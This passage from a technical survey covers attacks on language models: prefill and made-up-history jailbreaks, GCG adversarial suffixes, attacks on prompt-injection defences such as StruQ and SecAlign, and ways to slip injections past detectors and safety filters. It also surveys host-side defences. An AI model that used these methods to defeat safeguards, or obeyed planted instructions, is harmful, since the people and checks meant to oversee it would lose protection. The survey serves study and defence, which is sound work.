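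Training on one kind of attack carried over poorly to the other. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers. Each did very well on new examples of the attack it had trained on. But the copy trained on fake markers gained no resistance to misleading content, while the copy trained on misleading content improved only slightly against a few fake markers and not at all against those imitating Qwen's own template. The researchers accept that broader training may stop these particular attacks in future models, but a model trained this way could still rely on some other unreliable cue.

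The host knows the true role of every token, and an attacker can't change that. Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that examines a model's internal values, to detect which role the model assigns to each token. If the probe labels part of a tool result as user text, the host can flag it. They trained the probe on conversations made of random tokens, without any attacks, yet it separated forged turns from clean text almost perfectly. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, it did better than probes trained on real attacks. Asking the model who wrote the text also worked until the attacker added an instruction to lie about it, but the probe still caught those attacks. The probe can't detect an injection that persuades the model without posing as someone else, and it works only where the host can read the model's internal values.

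## What hosted services let a caller set

An attack on a hosted model works only if the host's interface accepts the input the attack needs. In the notation used earlier, the formatted prompt is $x = T(s, h, u, a)$, and the interface determines which of the system message $s$, the history $h$, the user message $u$ and the prefill $a$ a caller can write. The same model can therefore be easy to attack through one service and much harder through another.

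### Chat products and APIs

Someone who uses a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai writes only $u$, and the company's application supplies the rest. A developer with an API key replaces that application and so writes $s$, $h$ and $u$. Some services also let the developer write $a$.

A user can often become a developer just by opening an account. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model is open to all customers of the company's API. Accounts do give the host some control, because it can ban them and may keep records of what they sent. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, for example, says customers must accept 30 days of data retention for those two models.

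The main difference between services is whether they accept a prefill:

| Service | System message | Made-up assistant messages in the history | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, earlier models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, as a "developer" message | Yes | No |
| Google Vertex AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Accepted, but perhaps not continued |
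| Amazon Bedrock, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

The rows for Google, Microsoft and Amazon come from a 2026 test by Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro. It used made-up assistant messages and tried to extract system messages, so the Google and Microsoft services must accept both. The DeepSeek row comes from FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The "no" for OpenAI comes from a forum post that Do quotes, in which an OpenAI engineer ruled out prefill because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

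All of these interfaces take a list of messages. A raw completion endpoint gives the caller more control, and Azure's endpoint for GPT-3.5 let Jiang and colleagues delete the template. Anthropic also had an older text-completion interface, but its Python library dropped support for it in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The same release removed the library's settings for sampling randomness, the kind of settings Qi and colleagues had varied to get harmful answers from Llama-2. The server may still accept features that the library has dropped.

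Callers can weaken a model's refusals by changing only its settings. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic found that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when the caller switched off its reasoning or set its effort to low. Claude Opus 5.5 no longer lets callers switch off reasoning, but they can still lower the effort. Anthropic lists the removal of the reasoning switch among the changes that may break existing software and doesn't present it as a safety measure.

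### Anthropic's removal of prefill

Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If a request to that model or a later one ends with an unfinished assistant message, the API returns an error without running the model. Anthropic gives two reasons. In the system card, it calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". *Prompting best practices*, its guide for developers, explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary.

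Developers had many uses for it. Anthropic's older documentation recommended prefill for skipping introductions, enforcing formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play, and promised that "a little prefilling goes a long way". Anthropic now suggests these replacements:

| Former use of prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | A feature that restricts answers to a given structure |
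| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system message |
| Resuming an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks for the rest |
| Refreshing the model's instructions in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn |
| Getting around an unnecessary refusal | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |

The last use is the same technique as a prefill attack, applied to a harmless request. A host can't easily allow it for honest developers while blocking attackers, because the two groups differ only in what they ask for.

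The replacements also take work. Agno had to change its framework for building AI agents because conversations that ended with an assistant message caused silent failures or malformed requests. The framework now automatically adds a user message to the end of such conversations, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

The restriction is in the API, and the model itself can still be prefilled. When Anthropic tests Claude Opus 4.6 for bad behaviour, it lets an auditing program prefill the model's responses, and it tells the model that scores the results not to count what follows a prefill as an opportunity for real misuse. Later models haven't become steadily more resistant to prefill attacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to them than other recent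 Claude models.

API customers can still make up complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a full-turn prefill. In a typical attack, the made-up history shows the model already helping with something harmful, and the caller asks it to continue. Anthropic considers this weaker than prefilling an unfinished answer, presumably because the model writes the first word of its reply and so has a chance to refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the attack slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 but remained vulnerable.

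### Preserved thinking

Anthropic's second change limits how callers can edit the history. The API returns Claude's reasoning to the caller as an encrypted "thinking block", which the caller sends back with the next request so the model can build on it.

Let $c$ be everything that came before a block when the model wrote it, including the system message, the tool definitions and all earlier messages. Let $c'$ be everything before the block in a later request. On the models that run the check, the API accepts the block only if

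$$c' = c.$$

Otherwise, the API returns an error or removes the block, depending on the caller's settings. If it removes the block, the model answers without that reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check is meant to hinder unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning. Encryption alone did not prevent this, because a caller who changed the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic warns that models trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

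Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for accounts created from August 31 onwards. It started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. The same rule applies to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, while on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the check applies to every API account. The check also covers customers who reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On some models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that produced a block or a linked account can use it, so distillers can't move their collected conversations to a new account after a ban.

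Callers can still make up conversation history when thinking is preserved. They can have the API remove the thinking blocks, or write a conversation that never contained any. Anthropic's technical documentation explains how to add a message written by another company's model as ordinary text at the end of the conversation, which leaves Claude's earlier reasoning valid. A caller could presumably add a made-up assistant message the same way.

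The check does prevent a narrower attack, in which a caller gets the model to reason about a harmless request, then replaces that request with a harmful one and keeps the reasoning. Encryption should also make it hard to forge reasoning, such as the fake safety analysis that FAR.AI gave GPT-OSS.

Honest developers also have reasons to edit a conversation. Their software may summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic expects summarising to be the most common cause of problems. It offers server-side summarising and ways to add instructions and tools without changing earlier messages, but some of these are still in beta. Removing the blocks keeps old software working but can make the model generate much more text, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap.

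The check also makes it harder to clean up after a prompt injection. Suppose the bookshop's assistant reads a malicious web page and the bookshop later deletes the page from the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to delete every thinking block after that point too, so the model loses useful reasoning along with anything the page influenced. But leaving the history unchanged lets the API reuse more of its earlier computation, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

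### Trend Micro's prefill test

According to Do, the Trend Micro test compared prefills on 11 models at four providers, although the published results list only ten models. Each model received 420 attempts, divided among 14 versions of the attack. The attempts aimed to make the model write malicious code or reveal its system message.

| Model | Service | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 15.7% |
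| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | Blocked |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | Blocked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | Blocked |

An interface can block an attack that works on the underlying model. In the earlier tests, prefills worked on most requests to Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, two of the three blocked models. On Bedrock, the attack never reached either model because the service rejected any conversation that didn't end with a user message.

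The rates for the other seven are far below those in FAR.AI's study of open-weight models. The gap must come largely from how the two studies ran and scored the attacks. Greater resistance to prefills in hosted models doesn't explain it, because the self-hosted open-weight models in Do's test scored between 0.7% and 3.3%, lower than either Gemini or Claude.

One difference is the counting. Do averaged over all 14 versions, including those that rarely worked, while FAR.AI counted a request as broken if any of several prefills succeeded. If the 14 versions each succeeded independently at Gemini's rate of 15.7%, at least one would work on

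$$1 - (1 - 0.157)^{14} \approx 91\%$$

of requests. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, so the true figure would probably be lower. But an average of 15.7% is compatible with a high success rate for an attacker who tries every version.

Counting can't explain everything, though. A single prefill succeeded nearly every time on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with Do's 3.3% on Qwen3-32B. The models and goals differed, and a model may respond differently to a request for its system message than to a request for dangerous instructions. Do also leaves out how the testing software judged success.

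Some services may also have accepted the prefill without letting the model continue it. If a server adds an end-of-turn token after the prefill and opens a new assistant turn, the model receives the prefill as a finished message and can start again with a refusal. One of Do's examples suggests that this happened with GPT-4o on Azure, where the prefill was the start of a JSON object and the model began a new object with a different field name instead of completing the first. The same problem could have lowered the rates on the self-hosted models. The lack of an error message doesn't prove that the model continued the prefill, so a tester needs to check the answer itself.

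Most of the successful attacks combined a prefill with made-up conversation history. They described the model as an unrestricted assistant or put it in a pretend debugging mode, and added an earlier message in which the assistant agreed to cooperate. If a service blocks only the prefill, API customers can still use the rest of this attack.

### What an ordinary message can still do

These limits don't restrict what a person can write in $u$. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak in the user's message alone succeeded on every request. A person can also type the forged turns described earlier into a text box.

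Claude also has weaknesses of this kind. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions to make controlled drugs, but it occasionally complied when the same request used chemical notation or looked like an advanced exam question. Anthropic also found rare cases in which scientific language got the model to give significant help with explosives. Rejecting prefills doesn't stop these attacks, because they require only an ordinary message.

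### Wrapping and filtering

Hosts can also use filters, which examine the content of messages and answers, whereas server-side wrapping controls who can write each part of the prompt, whatever the text is about. Claude's API returns an error for a prefill because the request has the wrong form, even if its content is harmless. When a safety classifier on Claude Opus 5.5 flags a correctly formed request, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, with the policy area that caused it. The developer's software can then send the request to another model.

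Anthropic uses both methods against distillation. Preserved thinking stops callers from extracting reasoning by rewriting the history, but callers could still ask for it in a message. Anthropic therefore warns that Claude Opus 5.5 may decline requests that push it to reproduce its internal reasoning.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show the difference more clearly because they have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable to the public with extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. It gave Mythos only to approved partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a Fable user's cybersecurity request triggers a classifier, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Both models receive their prompts through the API, so the difference in protection comes from the filters.

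Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers of its chat and coding products run their own prompt filters. A customer can have each prompt sent to its own security server, which can reject it before the model processes it.

Filters can also help against prompt injection, where the attacker's text arrives inside a correctly formatted tool result. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 129 simulated browsing tasks with malicious instructions planted in them, allowing ten attempts per task:

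| Protection outside the model | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Safeguards in use at the time | 6.5% | 25 of 129 |
| Updated safeguards | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The zero may understate the risk, because Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to the earlier results, and an attacker who knew about these safeguards could try something new. The benefit also depends on the setting. In a similar test on coding tasks, safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 45.26% to 8.70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning switched off, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Mythos 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

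## Gradient attacks inside the field an attacker may write

Even if prefills and raw prompts are rejected, an attacker can still write in one field, such as a user message or a web page that an assistant reads. How much they can do there depends on what they know. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. Hand-written injections succeed against StruQ close to 0% of the time, while injections found with the model's gradients, which require a copy of the weights, succeed about 60% of the time. Both kinds of injection are ordinary text in the same span of the prompt.

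### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They assume that the user controls only the text after the user label. The attacker leaves the template and the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. The attacker searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. A prefill has the same purpose, but with GCG the model writes the opening itself, so a host can't block the attack by rejecting unfinished assistant messages.

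Let $q$ be the request, $z$ a suffix of $\ell$ tokens, $y$ the target opening and $N$ the size of the vocabulary. With the prefill empty, the attacker solves

$$\min_{z \in \{1,\dots,N\}^{\ell}} \mathcal{L}(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}(z) = -\log p\left(y \mid T(s, h, q \oplus z)\right).$$

The target both agrees to the request and restates it. If the target were only a word like "Sure", the search might find a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke, since that would also make "Sure" likely.

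With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. GCG narrows the search as follows:

1. Fill the suffix with placeholders, usually 20 exclamation marks.
2. Run the model on the whole formatted prompt and compute the gradient of the loss at each suffix position. If $g_{i,v}$ is the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, swapping the current token $z_i$ for $v$ should change the loss by about $g_{i,v} - g_{i,z_i}$. One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap.
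3. Keep the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which makes 5,120 swaps.
4. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each to find its actual loss.
5. Adopt the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 2. Zou and colleagues did this 500 times.

In one round with invented numbers, the suffix has two tokens, both "!", and the loss is 4.0, so the model gives the target opening a probability of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. The attacker keeps two candidate tokens for each position and tests three of the four.

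| Position | New token | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 1 | of | 3.5 | Not tested |
| 2 | seven | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | blue | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The new suffix, "! blue", raises the probability of the target to 4.1%. Swapping in "seven", which had the best estimate, would have lowered it. The attacker has to test the candidates because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one.

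To make one suffix work for many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 other requests, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. Suffixes fitted to single requests had succeeded 99% of the time with Vicuna and 56% with Llama-2, so the shared suffix did better on Llama-2.

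These rates are probably too high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes Zou and colleagues' test as counting any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. GCG also optimises only for the opening of the answer. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, show answers that start with the target words and then drift into irrelevant text. They report that many GCG-based methods succeed less than half the time on Llama-2 models when tested on HarmBench, a later set of harmful requests.

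### From tokens to text and back

GCG outputs a list of token numbers, but a chatbot's text box accepts only characters. The attacker has to convert the tokens to text, and the host's tokenizer then splits the text again, perhaps differently. Suppose the search finds the tokens "books" and "hop". As text they become "bookshop", which the tokenizer might split into "book" and "shop". The model then receives two tokens the attacker never tested, and the loss may be much higher.

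A suffix survives the trip if

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(z)) = z.$$

GCG normally discards candidates that fail this test, according to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). But a suffix can pass on its own and still have its tokens change when it joins the rest of the prompt. If the request ends in "arrive" and the suffix starts with "d", the tokenizer may produce the single token "arrived". Tokens can also merge where the suffix meets the template.

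*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing attacks, therefore tokenizes the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more impossible token sequences (ones that no text can produce) than earlier software did. The problem affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older check were impossible.

This obstacle hardly hinders an attacker, because the search can avoid such candidates. The stricter check, together with other tokenization fixes, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) likewise reports no noticeable loss when its attack converted candidates to text and tokenized them again before sending them to OpenAI's API.

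An attacker who can send token IDs can also split the same text into tokens in unusual ways. *Adversarial Tokenization* combined this method with GCG and got higher scores in most comparisons.

### An unknown prompt around the field

GCG needs the complete prompt to compute its loss, but a chatbot's user usually can't read the system message, and the author of a web page doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker can fit one suffix to many prompts and hope that it works on others. Zou and colleagues showed that this can work well when the request changes, but they kept the default template throughout and did not test unknown system messages.

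An attacker who injects an instruction may know almost nothing about the text around the field they control. The best available measurements of this case come from models with defences against prompt injection. On these models, ordinary GCG loses most of its effect when one suffix has to work on new prompts. For example, its success rate on one model protected by StruQ falls from 48% to 2%.

### Filters

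GCG suffixes are also easy to notice because they look like gibberish. Gibberish usually has high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text, so a host can reject messages whose perplexity exceeds some threshold. *Mask-GCG* (2025) reports that removing the least useful tokens from a suffix shortens it by 7.5% and lowers its perplexity by 24%. That would get a suffix slightly above the threshold past the filter, but it would still look nothing like a normal sentence.

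Some filters are models, and if their weights are public, an attacker can run GCG against them too. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new versions of such attacks, starting from 33 published methods. The agents targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI that reasons about a message before judging it. The attack adds 30 ordinary tokens to a harmful request so that the filter skips its reasoning and labels the request safe. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The test covered only the filter, and a real attacker would also have to get past the model behind it.

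Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested an attack on both at once. They used two benchmarks: OpenPromptInjection, which covers seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarising, and MMLU-PI, which consists of multiple-choice questions. Attention Tracker, a detector that measures whether a model's attention has moved away from its original instruction, raised no false alarms on either one. It missed none of the hand-written injections on the first benchmark but 69% on the second. Jia and colleagues then added the detector's score to GCG's loss:

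$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where the first term is high when the detector notices the injection and the second is high when the model is unlikely to do the attacker's task. The detector now missed 66% of injections on the first benchmark and all of them on the second. Every injection that escaped detection also got the model to do the attacker's task.

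PromptGuard, Meta's trained classifier, caught every hand-written injection but also flagged 89% of the clean texts in OpenPromptInjection and 84% of those in MMLU-PI, which would make it useless for most applications.

### Models with secret weights

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' weights, so an attacker has to find a suffix on open models and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and tried them on five commercial models with 388 requests:

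| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers. After about half of the 500 rounds of search, the success rate on commercial models began to drop, even though the loss on the open models was still falling slightly.

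All of these models are now obsolete, and newer evidence on transfer is mixed. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that even suffixes fitted to one model and one request transfer to others, so an attack takes less preparation than Zou and colleagues had assumed. But transfer seems to depend heavily on how similar the models are. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found suffixes on three defended open models and tried them on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. A suffix from a closely related Llama model succeeded 63.9% of the time, while suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models never worked.

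*Claudini* also reports that its attack algorithms worked on models they were not developed for, but the attacker still used the new model's gradients to run them. This doesn't show that a finished suffix would work on a model with secret weights. None of these newer results measures how well GCG suffixes work on the commercial models of late 2026, so the high rates from 2023 are weak evidence about those models.

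A host can also expose some of the information an attacker could get from the weights. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's API could return the probabilities of up to 20 likely next tokens. An attacker can use these probabilities instead of gradients, changing the suffix at random and keeping each change that makes the target opening more likely. But this search runs on the host's machines, so the host can limit or monitor the queries.

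### StruQ and SecAlign

Server-side wrapping should work best when the server marks untrusted text clearly and the model has learned to treat that text as data. StruQ and SecAlign do both. StruQ reserves special tokens to separate the trusted instruction from the data, and a filter removes those tokens from the data before it reaches the model. StruQ also trains the model on examples where the data contains planted instructions and the correct answer ignores them. If the bookshop's assistant used StruQ, the courier's web page would go in the data field, and the page's author could not write a real delimiter.

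SecAlign uses the same kind of delimiters and filter but a different training method. Each training example pairs an answer that follows the trusted instruction with one that follows the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

The developers tested both defences on 208 tasks from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. They ended the data with an instruction to print "Hacked" and counted an attack as successful if the answer began with that word. According to Pandya and colleagues, hand-written attacks almost never worked against either defence, and GCG almost never worked against SecAlign. Three studies in 2025 then tested the defences with stronger attacks or on more varied tasks.

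#### Varied tasks

Jia and colleagues replaced the single planted instruction with tasks from their two benchmarks. They also gave GCG a way around the delimiter filter. Like MetaBreak, this version replaces each reserved token with an ordinary one that has a similar vector, which gives the planted instruction a structure of its own. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a version of Llama-3-8B did the attacker's task, first on OpenPromptInjection and then on MMLU-PI:

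| Defence | Hand-written attack | GCG | GCG with imitation delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defences greatly reduced the hand-written attack. But GCG did well against StruQ on both benchmarks, and its score against SecAlign was three times higher on multiple-choice questions than on the other tasks. A test with one planted instruction would not have shown that. The GCG samples were small, with 50 task pairs from the first benchmark and 25 from the second.

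The defences also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Without any attack, its score on OpenPromptInjection fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign. On MMLU-PI, it fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and 0.34 with SecAlign. The developers had reported no such loss, but they had measured how often each version beat a much older model, and all versions did so about equally often.

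Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by role. Hand-written attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75, higher than on the undefended Llama model. The benchmarks join the instruction and the data into one prompt. If both arrived in the same message, the model could not rank them by role, so the results may not apply to applications that put outside text in a separate tool message.

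#### An attack on the model's attention

Pandya and colleagues first looked at why GCG did so badly against SecAlign. They ran it two ways on each of 50 tasks, once with candidates chosen by the gradient and once with random candidates. Both ways, they tested 512 candidates per round and kept the best. Averaged over several starting points, the final losses were about the same. The gradient contributed almost nothing, and having the weights was useful because it let the attacker test a quarter of a million candidates in private.

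Their own attack, ASTRA, makes better use of the weights. A model's attention heads divide their attention among the earlier tokens, with shares that add up to 1. ASTRA searches for tokens that move this attention to the planted instruction, on the theory that a model will follow an instruction if it effectively reads nothing else. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_{k} w_k \left(1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_k[n][j]\right),$$

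where $J$ holds the positions of the planted instruction and $A_k[n][j]$ is the share of attention that head $k$ gives to position $j$ when the model chooses its next token. The weight $w_k$ is larger for heads that strongly affect the probability of the target. Pandya and colleagues ignored the three quarters of heads with the least effect. They minimised this loss for 350 rounds and then switched to ordinary GCG for 150.

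They tested the attack on 40 AlpacaFarm tasks with SecAlign-protected versions of two models. The attacker could optimise 20 tokens after the planted instruction and, in some tests, a few more before it:

| Optimised tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 after | 12.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| 5 before, 20 after | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
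| 10 before, 20 after | 35.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 15 before, 20 after | 45.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% |

On Llama-3, adding five tokens helped GCG more than switching to ASTRA did. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's larger budget, but the added tokens were also in a new position. Position can matter too, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats it as a separate choice in GCG attacks. An attacker who writes a whole web page can use more than 20 tokens and need not put them at the end.

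StruQ was weaker. GCG alone, with 20 tokens after the instruction, broke 28 of the 40 tasks on Mistral and 23 on Llama-3. ASTRA then broke 10 of the 12 remaining tasks on Mistral and 8 of the 17 on Llama-3, for combined success rates of 95% and 77.5%.

#### Following the defence through its training

Checkpoint-GCG, an attack by Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The earliest checkpoint has no defence, so GCG easily finds a suffix that works on it. The next checkpoint is only slightly different, so the old suffix needs few changes. The attack repeats this for about a hundred checkpoints until it reaches the finished model.

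They tested it in two ways. In one, the attacker knew the whole prompt and fitted a suffix to it, as in the other studies. In the other, the attacker fitted one suffix to 10 AlpacaFarm tasks and used it unchanged on 198 new ones:

| Defence and model | GCG, known prompt | GCG, new prompts | Checkpoint-GCG, known prompt | Checkpoint-GCG, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 0.0% | 100% | 88.9% |
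| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 58.1% | 100% | 99.0% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 2.0% | 90% | 87.9% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 0.0% | 88% | 75.3% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 0.0% | 96% | 89.9% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 0.5% | 84% | 78.3% |

When the attacker didn't know the prompt, ordinary GCG nearly stopped working on five of the six models, but Checkpoint-GCG's success rate fell by at most 13 points. General suffixes therefore existed, but ordinary GCG usually failed to find them. On 500 prompts from a different dataset, the shared suffix for SecAlign's Llama model worked only 40.0% of the time, while the suffixes for the other two SecAlign models did about as well as before.

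Some of Checkpoint-GCG's advantage comes from running for many more rounds. When ordinary GCG ran for the same number of rounds, its success rate on new prompts rose from zero to 74.2% on StruQ's Llama model. The extra rounds alone did not break SecAlign, where the success rate never exceeded 3.5% on any model.

These studies report very different results for plain GCG on StruQ. Jia and colleagues cite an original result of 4%, and the replications with Llama-3-8B range from 26% to 88%. They used different tasks and sometimes different starting suffixes, and Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues trained their own copies of the defended models. GCG's results also vary a lot with the starting point, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it works.

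### How far these results are a worst case

A defender can reasonably object that these attackers have more knowledge and computing power than a real one would. They know the exact weights and usually the whole prompt, and they can run the model hundreds of thousands of times for one attack. Pandya and colleagues themselves call the assumption of full prompt knowledge "often unrealistic". Most people who plant instructions in web pages have none of these advantages, and both defences work fairly well against hand-written attacks.

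But StruQ and SecAlign had also tested their defences against attackers who knew the weights and the prompt. The later studies mostly kept that assumption and changed the attack or the tasks, so they undermine the original claim that SecAlign resists such attackers.

Some of the extra resources are also easier to get than they seem. A real attacker can't usually download a developer's checkpoints, but can imitate them when both the original and the defended weights are public. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues mixed the two in gradually changing proportions:

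$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{defended}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

With 51 such mixtures in place of real checkpoints, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 tasks against SecAlign's Llama model. It took 1,205 rounds on average, at about three seconds each on the researchers' A100 graphics hardware. Each attack therefore took roughly an hour, a modest amount of computing. However, this attacker still knew the prompt.

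The transfer test on Meta-SecAlign-8B removed that advantage too. An attacker can apply SecAlign's published training method to an open model, save the checkpoints and use them to search for a general suffix. The 63.9% success rate came from a suffix made this way, without access to the target's weights or knowledge of the new prompts. The attack required a closely related model with a similar defence, which an attacker can find for a model built on Llama but probably not for Claude or GPT. For those models, the white-box results show that this kind of training can leave serious weaknesses, but not that an outsider could find them.

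### Meta-SecAlign

Meta-SecAlign is a later version of the defence, with an improved training method and a separate role for untrusted input. *Claudini* tested it against an attacker who again had access to the model's weights. For each of 50 new AlpacaFarm instructions, the researchers planted another instruction in the untrusted role and allowed the attacker 20 optimised tokens. The best algorithms written by AI agents succeeded every time on the 70-billion-parameter model and 92% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter one. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time on the larger model.

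The agents had developed these algorithms on three unrelated models, with random words as targets, and so had not tailored them to Meta-SecAlign. *Claudini* argues that developers should have AI agents attack a new defence before claiming that it works.

Most of these attacks made a model print one fixed word, which is easier than getting it to carry out a complicated task. On 20 prompts with different planted instructions, Checkpoint-GCG still succeeded 80% of the time against SecAlign's Llama model, compared with 15% for GCG. An attacker who wants private data from a conversation also can't know the right output in advance, because it depends on text the attacker hasn't read. Pandya and colleagues did not test ASTRA on such goals, but they cite Imprompter, an earlier attack that used GCG to make models leak data from their conversations.

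## Open-weight models served by third parties

An attacker targeting an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Kimi can download the weights and the usual chat template and practise on an exact copy, unless the operator has altered the model. With Claude or GPT, the attacker has to develop the attack on other models and hope it transfers. Even with an exact copy, the attacker still has to get the finished attack into someone else's server, and what that server accepts depends on its operator and settings.

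### Four deployments

| Deployment | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can write | What wrapping adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own machine | Everything | The whole prompt, in any form | Nothing |
| A commercial host's API | Weights and usual template, but not the host's filters | The message list, and on some hosts a prefill or a raw prompt | Depends on what the host accepts |
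| A self-run server open to the internet | Weights and usual template | Usually the message list, a prefill and a raw prompt | Very little |
| A product with a text box | Weights and usual template, but not the system message | One user message, or a web page the product reads | Keeps the attacker out of the other spans |

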